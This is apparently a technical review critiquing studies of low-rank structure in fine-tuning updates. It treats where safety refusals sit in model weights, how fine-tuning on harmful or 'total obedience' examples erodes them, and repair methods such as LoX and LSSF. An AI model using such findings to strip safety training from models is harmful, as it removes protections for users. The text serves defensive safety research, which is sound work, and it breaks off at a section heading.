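Training 1% of the weights required a learning rate a hundred times higher than full training, and smaller selections needed still higher rates, so the change to each trained weight was not necessarily small. Training also collapsed more often than usual. The runs lasted only 100 to 150 steps, the models were small, and none of the tasks concerned safety. Adewuyi and colleagues cite earlier work in which random selections succeeded for supervised fine-tuning on language tasks but failed on vision tasks, so the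 result may not hold everywhere.

They explain it by suggesting that only a few directions in weight space affect the model's outputs much, and that each of these directions is spread over so many weights that any large random sample can reproduce it. In support, they report an effective rank of about 44 for the gradients from a 150-step run. But 150 gradient vectors can span at most 150 dimensions, so the 44 should be compared with 150 rather than with the model's 490 million dimensions, which makes the result much weaker.

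Adewuyi and colleagues' result also doesn't conflict with the nearly full-rank updates that Mukherjee and colleagues reported. Adewuyi and colleagues treated the gradient of the whole model as one long list of numbers and counted how many independent lists appeared over time. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the rank of the update to each weight matrix after training. Even if the gradient at every step were a multiple of the same list, so that the rank across time was one, the numbers in that list could still form full-rank matrices.

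### Training a small update and shrinking a large one

The success of LoRA doesn't show that unrestricted training makes low-rank updates, and neither does research on intrinsic dimension. Altaf cites work by Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021), who showed that fine-tuning can succeed within a small random subspace. In the basic version of this method, the new weights are

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is the list of all pretrained weights, P is a fixed random matrix and z is a short list of d numbers, the only ones that training adjusts. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches a chosen level of performance, usually 90% of that of full fine-tuning. But d is not the rank of an update. If d is 1, training can only scale one random list of numbers up or down. Rearranged into weight matrices, that list is random noise, which has full rank. A task can therefore have an intrinsic dimension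 of a few hundred while every solution in the subspace has full-rank updates.

Li and colleagues compared a trained low-rank update with a truncated full update. They took a Llama-3.1-8B model that had been fully fine-tuned on mathematics and kept only the strongest directions of its update. They also trained a rank-512 LoRA adapter of about the same size on the same data.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | MATH |
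|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 88.9 | 61.2 |
| LoRA adapter | 74.4 | 49.8 |
| Full update, truncated to a similar size | 69.8 | 33.8 |
| Full update, compressed with D-QRELO | 84.8 | 57.4 |

On MATH, a set of harder problems, the adapter beat the truncated update by 16 points. LoRA training adjusts all its directions to work together under the rank limit. Full training has no such limit, so it does not necessarily put everything important in the strongest directions. The best compact model came from training all the weights and then compressing them without requiring low rank.

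Safety training is a similar example. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three instruction-tuned models on 4,000 attempts to trick a model into harmful answers, each paired with a safe response. They trained each model once by updating all the weights and once with LoRA. They then measured harmful compliance on a separate set of attempts, and utility on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

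| Model | Training | Harmful compliance | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 40.1% | 70.4 |
| | all weights | 0.1% | 67.2 |
| | LoRA | 7.8% | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 18.3% | 54.5 |
| | all weights | 0.1% | 9.3 |
| | LoRA | 0.5% | 53.5 |
| Mistral-7B | none | 56.7% | 56.8 |
| | all weights | 0.0% | 6.3 |
| | LoRA | 7.2% | 53.4 |

LoRA made the models much safer with little loss of utility, which is good evidence that a low-rank update can add refusals. It is not evidence that the full-weight update had low rank, because the two methods produced very different models. Full-weight training on safety data alone left Llama and Mistral refusing many harmless requests and almost unable to pass the knowledge test, so the adapters can hardly be approximations of those updates.

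The starting models had also already learned to refuse some requests, so we cannot infer the shape of the original alignment updates from the adapters. Mou and colleagues describe safety as occupying a low-rank subspace, but the low rank comes from their use of LoRA. LoRA's advantage also depended on the training method. With DPO, LoRA lowered harmful compliance in Qwen only to 29.4%, while full training on the same safety data lowered it to 16.0%.

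### Does an unchanged effective rank mean superficial training?

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timber*, looked for evidence of the superficial alignment hypothesis in seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They computed the entropy effective rank of the full weight matrix W before and after post-training. The values were almost identical. For example, one key projection matrix in Qwen3-14B had an effective rank of 935 both before and after. They took this as evidence that post-training is superficial and largely preserves the singular directions learned in pretraining.

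Effective rank depends only on the singular values, so the inference about directions doesn't follow. Rotating every singular direction of W would ruin the model but leave the effective rank of W unchanged. In addition, measurements of W mostly reflect pretraining, as an earlier section explained.

Altaf tested the inference with random updates. For each attention and MLP matrix of Qwen3-0.6B, the first version added random noise, scaled to the size of the real post-training update, to the base weights. The second version kept the real update's singular values but randomized its directions.

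| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Change in effective rank of W |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% | none |
| Base plus random noise, two draws | 4.1% and 4.8% | 0.50% (first draw) |
| Base plus real singular values in random directions | 5.8% | 0.48% |
| Base plus real update (the instruction-tuned model) | 64.5% | 0.13% |

All these updates barely change the effective rank, but the random ones destroy most of the model's ability to solve the problems. Random updates with the real singular values lowered accuracy by 53.8 points (95% interval 50.9 to 56.6). Some of the damaged models' answers hit the length limit, but even the completed answers were right only 7% to 8% of the time, compared with 63% for the base model. An update that barely changes the effective rank can therefore be superficial, deep or destructive.

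The version with real singular values differs from the real update only in its directions, so it gets the same score on every rank measure of ΔW, from threshold count to stable rank. Yet the real update produces a working assistant, and this version ruins the model.

The real update changed the effective rank less than random noise did, by a factor of 1.6 to 3.8 across seven pairs of models, so post-training is not random in this respect. The damage test covers one small model and one task. It shows that this measurement can't be used to tell whether post-training is superficial, but it doesn't show that post-training is deep.

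### Comparing Timber's edit with plain rescaling

Wu and colleagues also used effective rank to edit models. Their method, Timber, computes the entropy effective rank of ΔW, rounds it up to a whole number K, and keeps the K strongest directions unchanged. It multiplies the remaining singular values by a factor λ between 0 and 1, or removes them. They aim to move the model slightly back towards its base version, which tends to produce more varied answers.

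They reported that average scores on five benchmarks rose for all seven models, by 0.38 to 1.71 points. They used another mathematics test to choose λ for each model from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. With λ fixed at 0.2, the value they recommend, the gains range from 0.04 to 1.71 points.

In some cases, most of the average gain came from a single benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B improved by 6.7 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, which accounts for about 1.3 points of its average gain of 1.71. Qwen3-0.6B improved by 5.1 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, which accounts for 1.0 point of its average gain of 1.26.

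The Timber comparison on Qwen3-8B gives an idea of how noisy the scores are. Eight simple truncations, all keeping at least 95% of the energy, produced average scores between 73.8 and 74.6, in no clear order. The unedited model scored 74.1 and Timber 74.8. Timber's gain of 0.7 points is about the same size as the 0.8-point spread among these nearly equivalent truncations.

When an update's entropy effective rank is close to that of noise, using that rank as the cutoff also changes the update very little. In Qwen3-0.6B, Altaf found that the cutoff left 83% of the directions and 98.9% of the energy untouched. Altaf compared Timber with two larger edits on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. One used stable rank as the cutoff and halved the singular values beyond it. The other selected no directions and multiplied the entire update by about 0.75, which shrank it to the same size as the stable-rank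 edit did.

The table shows the change in percentage points from the unedited model, with 95% intervals. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is right, and pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight sampled answers is right.

| Edit | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Timber, λ = 0.2 | 0.0 (−0.8 to +0.8) | +0.2 (−1.4 to +1.8) |
| Timber, λ = 0.5 | +0.7 (0.0 to +1.6) | +0.8 (−0.6 to +2.3) |
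| Stable-rank cutoff, tail halved | +0.6 (−0.5 to +1.7) | +1.8 (+0.2 to +3.5) |
| Whole update × 0.75 | +3.4 (+2.4 to +4.5) | +2.7 (+1.1 to +4.2) |

Timber had no clear effect, and plain rescaling did better than the stable-rank edit of equal size on both measures. Choosing directions by their strength therefore added nothing here. The 0.75 scaling is a much larger edit than Timber's, so comparing those two is less fair. Altaf also tried a uniform scaling as small as Timber's edit, on 300 problems. It changed pass@1 by +0.8 points (−0.8 to +2.4), but bf16 rounding erased most of that edit.

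Wu and colleagues reported the gain of 5.1 points for this model on GPQA-Diamond, where Altaf found changes of +0.9, +0.4 and +0.9 points for the three values of λ. All the intervals included zero, and the widest ran from −2.1 to +4.0. That excludes a gain of five points under Altaf's settings but not one of one to three points. Altaf's prompt, number of samples and maximum answer length differed from the original ones, though doubling the length limit made little difference. Altaf also didn't test the mode in which Qwen3 reasons at length before answering, where Wu and colleagues reported gains that grew with the number of samples.

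Plain rescaling does not reliably improve the model either. A stronger version lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by 3.1 points (−7.1 to +0.9). In Wu and colleagues' own test on Llama-3.2-1B, multiplying the update by 0.95 helped slightly, but shrinking it further quickly made the model worse than the original. *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, by Irsoy, Cheng and colleagues, studies the same kind of scaling to recover abilities that instruction tuning weakens. The best strength seems to depend on the model and the task.

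GSM8K has another weakness as a test of what an edit preserves. The base model already scores 59.5% with a suitable prompt, compared with 64.5% for the instruction-tuned model, so an edit could undo much of post-training and lower the score only slightly. Deleting everything beyond the stable-rank cutoff, which held 59% of the update's energy, lowered the score by only 4.2 points on the first 300 problems. A behaviour the base model lacks, such as consistent refusal, would be a more demanding test.

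Rescaling is a useful control for newer edits too. *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* reports that the part of a reinforcement learning update that improves reasoning lies largely within the base model's own singular directions, and that keeping only this part improves performance. But removing the rest also makes the update smaller, which could itself explain the gain. To attribute the gain to the choice of directions, researchers would need to show that the edited model outperforms one whose whole update was shrunk by the same amount.

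## Isolating the strongest directions and testing what they do

To test whether an update's strongest directions cause a behaviour, a researcher can split the update and load each piece separately. Choosing a cutoff k divides the update into a head of the k strongest directions and a tail of the rest:

ΔW = ΔW(head) + ΔW(tail)

The researcher adds each part to the base model separately, then compares the resulting head-only and tail-only models with the base model and the fully updated one.

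If the head-only model behaves like the fully updated model, the head is sufficient for the behaviour. If the tail-only model loses the behaviour, the head is necessary, because the tail-only model is the updated model with the head removed. A head can pass one test and fail the other. If neither the head nor the tail produces the behaviour alone, the behaviour depends on their combination. Finding out whether training could have reached the same result using only k directions would require a new training run.

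*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies both tests to models that control robots. In one model, π0.5, keeping only the four strongest directions of each matrix's update preserved nearly all of the improvement from reinforcement learning. With those four directions removed instead, the model scored lower on five of six benchmarks than it had before reinforcement learning.

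Results for another model, GR00T, were less uniform. On one benchmark, training the modules under study raised the score from 62.4 to 81.6. The head alone reached 81.2 and the tail alone 65.2. On another, training raised the score from 75.6 to 84.8. The head alone reached 84.0 and the tail alone 81.2. The head alone produced most of the gain on both benchmarks, but on the second, the tail alone also produced more than half.

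### Why the size of each piece matters

The head contains the largest singular values by definition, so it may have more effect than the tail simply because it is a bigger change to the weights. One remedy is to make the head as large as the full update by multiplying it by ‖ΔW‖/‖ΔW(head)‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the energy. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* and *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) both do this with a head of one direction.

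Rescaling changes what the experiment tests. In Cai and colleagues' updates, the strongest direction had on average 19% of the update's norm after reinforcement learning, 11% after DPO and 8% after supervised fine-tuning. Rescaling therefore made it roughly 5, 9 and 13 times as strong as in the trained model. A good score shows that the amplified direction is sufficient, but the direction may not be sufficient at its original strength.

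On MATH-500, a set of math problems, the rescaled direction recovered 100% of the trained model's accuracy for reinforcement learning, 62% for DPO and 2.5% for supervised fine-tuning. Cai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning concentrates its gains in one direction, while supervised fine-tuning needs many.

These percentages don't subtract the base model's own score. In one of the paper's reinforcement learning runs, the model reached 87% of its final accuracy a tenth of the way through training, so 62% may represent no gain. The 2.5% almost certainly means the edit broke the model. The supervised update was about a thousand times larger than the reinforcement learning update, and rescaling concentrated all of that size in one direction per matrix. The reinforcement learning result is better evidence of sufficiency, but the comparison with supervised fine-tuning mostly shows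 how much damage a large rank-one edit can do.

Other controls keep the head at its original strength. A researcher can shrink the full update to the head's size, enlarge the tail to match the head, or replace the head with random directions of equal energy. If the head's effect still differs from the effects of these alternatives, size does not explain the difference.

### Head-only and tail-only adapters

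Zhang and colleagues ran the most detailed head and tail experiment on preference training. They used DPO to train two rank-64 LoRA adapters from the same base model. Run-Direct favoured short tasks that need only extraction or simple computation, and Run-Deliberate favoured tasks that need several steps. The team then split each matrix's update into its 16 strongest directions (the head) and the remaining 48 (the tail).

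All the tasks had answers that a program could check. Some tests resembled the training tasks, and others required transfer to unfamiliar tasks. A third group, the "trap" tests, was meant to expose shortcuts and overcomplicated solutions. Each test came in two wordings, and the table gives the average accuracy over both.

| Model | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Trap tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
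| Base | 14.5% | 6.2% | 29.2% |
| Run-Direct, full update | 22.8% | 5.3% | 50.0% |
| Run-Direct, head only | 0.9% | 2.7% | 13.2% |
| Run-Direct, tail only | 14.5% | 6.2% | 28.9% |
| Run-Deliberate, full update | 23.0% | 2.1% | 49.9% |
| Run-Deliberate, head only | 4.3% | 16.0% | 45.0% |
| Run-Deliberate, tail only | 14.5% | 6.2% | 28.2% |

The tail-only models are almost indistinguishable from the base model, so removing the head cancels the effect of training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the head has the dominant effect on behaviour. The head alone does move the model much further from the base than the tail does, but it does not reproduce the full update's effect. Judged by the average difference across the six scores, the head-only model is a worse approximation of the fully updated model than the base model is. It differs from the fully updated model by 20.5 percentage points in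 Run-Direct and 12.5 in Run-Deliberate, compared with 10.2 and 11.1 for the base model.

The head is therefore necessary here but not sufficient. The tail's effect also depends on whether the head is present. Adding Run-Direct's tail to the base model leaves accuracy on familiar tasks at 14.5%, while adding it to the head-only model raises accuracy from 0.9% to 22.8%. Part of this could be due to formatting, because the scoring program grades only the text after a fixed marker, and a model that stopped writing the marker would score zero even if its reasoning were correct.

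Zhang and colleagues did not match the head and tail in size. The tail may have done nothing on its own only because it was a small change to the weights. They could have tested this by enlarging the tail to the head's size or by loading 16 of the 64 directions at random.

Their recombined adapters provide a partial check. They joined the head from each run to the tail from the other and compared the six scores again. The model with Run-Direct's head and Run-Deliberate's tail differed by only 3.4 points from the model with Run-Direct's head alone. The opposite combination differed by 3.2 points from the model with Run-Deliberate's head alone. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the head determines which run's problem-solving style the model adopts.

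But the mixed adapters resemble isolated heads more than trained models. The mixed adapter with Run-Direct's head is 18.3 points from the full Run-Direct update, further than it is from either tail-only model. Adding a head's own tail changed its scores by 12.5 or 20.5 points, while adding the other run's tail changed them by just over 3. Tail size can't explain this difference unless one tail was much larger than the other. Each tail seems to contain adjustments that work only with the head from the same run, which a test of the tail alone can't detect.

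### Training with only the head

To test whether the strongest directions are enough for learning, Zhang and colleagues repeated the training and edited the adapter after every optimizer step. In one version they kept only the 16 strongest directions of each matrix's current update, and in another they removed those 16.

| Training | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Trap tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
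| None (base model) | 13.9% | 6.8% | 29.4% |
| Run-Direct, unrestricted | 27.8% | 11.5% | 50.6% |
| Run-Direct, head only | 16.3% | 1.0% | 30.5% |
| Run-Deliberate, unrestricted | 32.5% | 6.6% | 56.5% |
| Run-Deliberate, head only | 19.8% | 2.3% | 31.8% |

Head-only training improved performance on familiar tasks but recovered less than a third of the full gain, and it worsened performance on unfamiliar tasks. Tail-only training left scores exactly the same as the base model's on all three kinds of test in both runs.

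The tail-only result follows almost directly from the procedure. Deleting the 16 strongest directions after every step removes any direction that has begun to grow, so none can build up. The result therefore doesn't show that the directions in a finished tail can't support learning.

Head-only training has a similar problem. A new direction has to become one of the 16 strongest within a single step or the procedure deletes it, even if it would have become important later. The procedure also rewrites the adapter's two thin matrices at every step, which unrestricted training doesn't do. Optimizers such as Adam keep running averages for every entry, and after a rewrite these averages no longer match the entries unless they are converted too. An ordinary LoRA adapter with a rank limit of 16 would avoid both problems. If it matched the rank-64 adapter, head-only training's failure would be due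 to the repeated deletion, not the lack of a tail.

The scores on unfamiliar tasks also vary too much to support conclusions from small differences. With unrestricted training, Run-Direct scored 11.5% on these tasks in this experiment, above the base model, but its full update scored 5.3% in the earlier experiment, slightly below the base model.

### Do consistent preferences create the head?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that directions shared by many prompts and preferences accumulate in the head, while conditional or conflicting ones stay in the tail. Their test with mismatched answer pairs offers only behavioural evidence for this. With a quarter of the pairs replaced, accuracy on familiar tasks was 16.1% in Run-Direct and 24.3% in Run-Deliberate. With all of them replaced, it fell to 9.5% and 3.1%, both below the base model.

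The models trained on fully corrupted data did worse than the base model, so training had clearly changed them. Altaf's half-swapped preference run suggests that their updates may have had heads as strong as those of any other update. Consistent preferences may still affect which directions make up the head and what those directions do.

### LoX: strengthening the head of a safety update

None of those experiments measured refusal, but Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied safety training directly in *LoX*. They used DPO to train Llama-2-7B on 22,500 to 65,600 pairs from Anthropic's human preference dataset, then fine-tuned the aligned models on GSM8K math problems. They measured harmful compliance on 100 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and counted a response as harmful only if another language model gave it the worst of five safety ratings.

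Before fine-tuning, they loaded only the strongest directions of each alignment update onto the base model. For the model trained on the most data, six directions per matrix were enough to reduce harmful compliance to the aligned model's level. Three were enough for the other models they tested. They call this number the "effective rank", but it depends on behaviour and is unrelated to the spectral measures of that name.

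A small part of the update was enough for low harmful compliance. In the model that needed six directions, even the ten strongest held only about 15% of the update's energy, and Perin and colleagues did not scale them up. However, they measured only harmful compliance in this test, so a model that answered everything with nonsense would also pass. They also didn't test the tail alone, which held more than 85% of the energy and might have produced refusals too, so the result doesn't show that the head is necessary.

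Perin and colleagues then measured how much of the update still lay in its original top subspace after fine-tuning. If the columns of U are the k strongest output directions of the alignment update, the measure for any update M is

R(M) = ‖UUᵀM‖ / ‖M‖

They computed R for the alignment update alone and for the total change from the base model after fine-tuning. These are the values for k = 10, averaged over matrices:

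| Preference pairs | R before fine-tuning | R after | Ratio | Harmful compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22,500 | 0.431 | 0.170 | 0.39 | 53% |
| 32,800 | 0.406 | 0.182 | 0.45 | 32% |
| 45,000 | 0.471 | 0.219 | 0.46 | 36% |
| 65,600 | 0.387 | 0.218 | 0.56 | 15% |

They interpret the fall in R as fine-tuning eroding a low-rank safety subspace. But R is a share of the total, so it also falls if fine-tuning adds weight changes in other directions while leaving the safety directions untouched. In the bottom row, an unrelated update with 2.15 times the energy of the alignment update would reduce R from 0.387 to 0.218 without removing anything. An update that large is plausible, since the fine-tuning used ten times the learning rate of the alignment training. Comparing the size of UUᵀM before and after fine-tuning, without dividing by the total, would help distinguish between these explanations.

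The link with harmful compliance rests on four models that were also trained on different amounts of safety data, which could explain both columns. Perin and colleagues also give figures of 33% and 47% for what appears to be the first model on the same task. If the 33% figure is used, only the model trained on the most data would stand out. Differences in the ratio R between models have to shrink as k approaches full rank, where R is 1 for every update, but Perin and colleagues take the shrinkage they observe as a sign that the top directions matter most.

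Their method, LoX, strengthens the head before anyone fine-tunes the model:

W(LoX) = W(base) + ΔW + α·UUᵀΔW

With k = 6 and α = 1.25, the six strongest directions become 2.25 times as strong. The table shows harmful compliance for the model aligned on 65,600 pairs after several kinds of fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% |
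| Dolly, another general instruction set | 52% | 7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| 10 examples that train total obedience | 84% | 42% |

LoX barely changed accuracy on GSM8K after fine-tuning, from 37.1% to 36.5%. But before fine-tuning, it lowered the model's helpfulness rating from 2.08 to 1.79 out of 5 and shortened some responses to harmful requests to a single word. Its safety benefit also varied. For the model aligned on 22,500 pairs, LoX raised harmful compliance after the obedience attack from 69% to 81%. In Mistral-7B, it reduced compliance after Alpaca training only from 80% to 77%, or from 69% to 66% with more alignment data.

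The obedience attack also allows a rough comparison between changes of similar size. Strengthening the six directions with α = 1.25 adds a change at most about 0.48 times the size of the alignment update, and harmful compliance was 42%. Strengthening the whole update with α = 0.5 adds a change 0.5 times its size, and compliance was 51%. The three runs behind the 42% ranged from 12% to 77%, so the six directions have no clear advantage. The best setting used 100 directions and reached 7%, whereas strengthening the six directions with α at 0.5 or 0.75 made the model less safe than leaving it alone. On Alpaca, the six directions gave the lowest compliance at every strength tried.

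Perin and colleagues argue that LoX works because it moves the model away from the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, into a region where small changes do less harm. This could be true even if refusal also depends on the tail, because fine-tuning would still have to push the model further. R rises after LoX, but this isn't independent evidence, because the method enlarges the component that R measures. LoX shows that the head of an alignment update can make refusals more durable, but not that ordinary fine-tuning destroys safety by damaging the head, or that the head serves safety alone.

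### LSSF: choosing the rank by entropy

In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) repair a model that fine-tuning has already made unsafe, whereas LoX prepares a model before fine-tuning. They tested their method mainly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

They first fine-tune the aligned model on 500 harmful requests with harmful answers. They then subtract the fine-tuned model's weights from the aligned model's and call the difference a safety vector. This vector is the harmful update with its sign reversed, not the update that originally aligned the model.

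They then choose a subspace using the aligned model's activations. They run 128 harmful requests with refusals through the model, collect the outputs of each weight matrix, standardize them and compute their singular values. If pᵢ is direction i's share of the energy in these outputs, the entropy of the first r directions is

H(r) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pᵣ ln pᵣ)

The method keeps r output directions, where r is the smallest number for which H(r) divided by the entropy of all the directions exceeds a threshold η. It then projects the safety vector onto those directions, scales the result and adds it to the damaged model.

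This "singular value entropy" is a cutoff, like the 90% energy rank, rather than an effective rank. It gives weak directions more weight than an energy cutoff does. For a spectrum with one singular value of 30 and 999 values of 1, the first 51 directions contain half the energy, but it takes 456 to reach half the entropy, so the retained subspace may not be very small. With η at 0.9, two attention matrices in the same Llama layer differed by more than 30 percentage points in the share of directions kept, so at least one of them kept over 30% of its directions.

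Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary tasks with harmful examples mixed in, then applied the repair. They compared it with RESTA, an earlier method that adds a safety vector without projecting it. These are the results for Llama, with harmful compliance measured on AdvBench:

| Fine-tuning task | Measure | No repair | RESTA | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News classification | Harmful compliance | 96% | 49% | 0% |
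| | Accuracy | 86% | 69% | 85% |
| Question classification | Harmful compliance | 96% | 67% | 0% |
| | Accuracy | 63% | 25% | 64% |
| Medical answers | Harmful compliance | 89% | 9% | 1% |
| | Similarity to reference answers (BLEU) | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

The repair works, but the experiment's design makes it hard to tell where safety is located in the weights. The harmful examples mixed into the fine-tuning data came from the same collection, PKU-SafeRLHF, as the 500 used to make the safety vector. Adding that vector therefore subtracts an update much like the one that caused the damage, which could work no matter where the original alignment training had stored refusal.

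A second experiment avoids this problem. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist attempts to trick it. This raised its rate of safe responses on AdvBench from 87% to 98% but lowered its score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 68.3 to 20.0. Adding only the projected part of this update to the original model also gave 98% safe responses, with a reasoning score of 68.5. The discarded part was therefore unnecessary for the measured safety gain, which is good evidence that the useful part of the update can be compressed.

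It's less clear that the choice of subspace was responsible. Projection also makes an update smaller, and scaling down the whole update might have kept the safety gain with less damage. The comparison with DARE doesn't test this because DARE's rescaling preserves the update's average effect. The paper's experiments suggest that strength matters. With η at 0.5, the repair left the model less safe, but setting the weight on the strongest direction above 2.5 brought safety close to the aligned model's level. Because the formula applies this weight twice, a weight of 2.5 multiplies that direction's contribution by 6.25.

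The comparison also lacks a random subspace of equal rank. A random subspace with 30% of the output directions would keep about 30% of the safety vector's energy, which might be enough if the vector is as redundant as the updates that still work after some of their entries are randomly dropped. Zhou and colleagues offer a proof that the safety vector and the aligned model share a low-rank subspace, but it assumes that the part of the vector that harms general ability lies outside the strongest activation directions. Those directions come only from harmful requests and refusals, with no harmless prompts for comparison, so they may largely reflect features common to all text.

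## Scoring weights and directions with SNIP, Wanda and ActSVD

Splitting an update into a head and a tail tests two large pieces of it. Researchers looking for a small safety region more often score every weight or direction in the aligned model and examine the ones that score highest. An importance score estimates how much removing one weight or direction would change a behaviour. Removing each weight in turn would measure this directly, but a model with seven billion weights would need seven billion tests. Scoring all the weights together takes only one or two passes through the model for each example.

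Wei and colleagues applied three such scores to safety. They took SNIP and Wanda from research on pruning, which shrinks models by deleting weights, and developed ActSVD themselves. Pruning removes the weights with the lowest scores, but researchers looking for safety weights focus on those with the highest. Success in pruning is therefore only indirect evidence that a score can identify the weights behind refusal.

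### SNIP estimates the change in the loss

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) proposed the SNIP score as a way to prune networks before training. They multiply each weight w by a switch c, which is 1 if the weight is present and 0 if it is removed. The effect of removing the weight is the difference between the loss at c = 1 and the loss at c = 0. In Wei and colleagues' version, the loss is the negative log probability of a chosen response, so a low loss on refusals means that the model is likely to produce them.

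Measuring that difference would take a separate run for every weight, so Lee and colleagues replace it with the slope of the loss at c = 1. Because c multiplies w, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂c = w × ∂L/∂w

One forward and one backward pass supply this slope for every weight. Wei and colleagues take its absolute value for each example and average over the calibration set:

SNIP score of Wᵢⱼ = average of |Wᵢⱼ × ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ|

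This first-order estimate assumes that the slope stays constant as the weight goes to zero, but real losses curve. For example, if the loss depends on one weight as (w − 2)² and training has brought w to 2, the slope is zero and so is the SNIP score, yet removing the weight raises the loss from 0 to 4. Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1989, instead uses the curvature H and scores the weight as w²H/2. Here H is 2, so the score is 4, which equals the actual increase in loss.

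The error matters most where a model is already confident, because the loss is nearly flat there. The refusals Wei and colleagues used came from Llama-2-7B-chat itself, so that model probably already assigned them high likelihood. Lee and colleagues designed the score for untrained networks, which don't have this problem.

Taking the absolute value also discards the sign, which matters for locating refusal because a high score can belong to a weight whose removal would make refusal more likely. Lee and colleagues dropped the sign to keep any connection with a strong influence on the loss, so that later training could use it. Because the averaging comes after the absolute value, a weight that raises the loss on half the examples and lowers it equally on the other half gets a high score despite having no average effect.

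SNIP also scores each weight as if all the others stayed unchanged. Removing one weight changes the loss gradients for the rest, so we can't add up a million scores to find the effect of removing a million weights.

### Wanda measures the change in a layer's output

Each output of a weight matrix is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights. Removing the weight Wᵢⱼ takes Wᵢⱼxⱼ away from output i at every token and leaves every other output of that matrix alone. If we square these changes, add them over all tokens and take the square root, we get the score that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*:

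Wanda score of Wᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of input j's squared values over the calibration tokens. For a single weight this isn't an estimate. It is exactly the size of the change in the layer's output, and computing it takes no gradients.

Sun and colleagues included the inputs because, in large language models, a few inputs are about a hundred times larger than the rest, so a small weight on one of them can matter more than a large weight elsewhere. When they deleted half of LLaMA-7B's weights, chosen by size alone, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 5.68 to 17.29. When they chose the weights with Wanda, it rose only to 7.26.

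The score is exact only when we remove at most one weight from each row. Suppose two inputs are always equal and their weights are 1 and −1. Their contributions cancel, so removing both weights leaves the output unchanged, even though each has the same positive score. If both weights are 1, removing both changes the output twice as much as removing one.

SparseGPT, a slower pruning method, uses the matrix XᵀX, which records how every pair of inputs varies together. Sun and colleagues show that its score becomes the square of Wanda's if we keep only the diagonal of that matrix, which discards the relationships between different inputs, and drop a small term that SparseGPT adds for numerical stability.

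Wanda also measures only the change in the layer's output, which later layers may amplify or cancel. SNIP accounts for later layers to first order, because the gradient passes back through them. *Wanda++* (2025) adds gradient information to Wanda's pruning formula.

### A row where SNIP and Wanda disagree

In a simple example, one row of a matrix has two weights, and the response has two tokens. The first input is active only at the first token, and the second input only at the second. The loss is more sensitive to the output at one token than at the other.

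| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | −2 |
| Input when active | 10 | 1 |
| Change in loss per unit of output at that token | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| Wanda score | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| SNIP score | 0.5 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.05 | 2 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.8 |

The first weight's Wanda score is 2.5 times the second's, but its SNIP score is only one sixteenth of the second's. The two methods disagree because removing the first weight changes the output more, but at a token where the loss hardly depends on the output.

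Both scores omit signs, so they don't show whether removing a weight raises or lowers the loss. Removing the first weight lowers the output by 5 and the loss by about 0.05, so the refusal becomes slightly more likely. Removing the second raises the output by 2 and the loss by about 0.8.

### ActSVD scores directions instead of weights

ActSVD starts from a layer's outputs on the calibration set. If each column of X holds the inputs at one token, the outputs are WX, and their singular value decomposition is

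WX = USVᵀ

The columns of U are output directions, and each singular value in S gives the size of the outputs along one of them. To keep only the r strongest, Wei and colleagues replace W with

Ŵ = UᵣUᵣᵀW

where Uᵣ holds the first r columns of U. They prove that no other matrix of rank r reproduces the layer's outputs on those data more closely. By the Eckart–Young theorem, UᵣUᵣᵀWX is the closest rank-r matrix to WX, and it is exactly what Ŵ produces from the inputs X. Any other rank-r replacement for W also gives outputs of rank r at most, so it can't do better.

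An ordinary SVD of W can rank the same directions in the opposite order from ActSVD, which decomposes W's outputs on calibration data. Suppose W multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 1, without mixing them. Its singular values are then 10 and 1, and the first direction holds 99% of its energy. Now suppose that in the calibration data the first input is 0.05 at one token, the second is 1 at another, and both are otherwise zero. The outputs have sizes 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 and 1 × 1 = 1, so ActSVD ranks the second direction first, with 80% of the output energy.

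ActSVD correctly scores the effect of removing several directions from a layer at once, which Wanda does not do for weights. The directions are perpendicular, so the squared changes from removing each one add up to the total. Both methods measure only the change in the layer's own output, not how that change affects later layers.

None of the three scores fully accounts for interactions between layers. Like Sun and colleagues, Wei and colleagues reduce this problem by pruning one transformer block at a time and recomputing the outputs after each removal. In ordinary pruning, this keeps the later scores accurate because the earlier blocks still work nearly as before. But removing the most important weights damages the earlier blocks, so the scores for later blocks come from an already damaged model.

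### What the calibration data contribute

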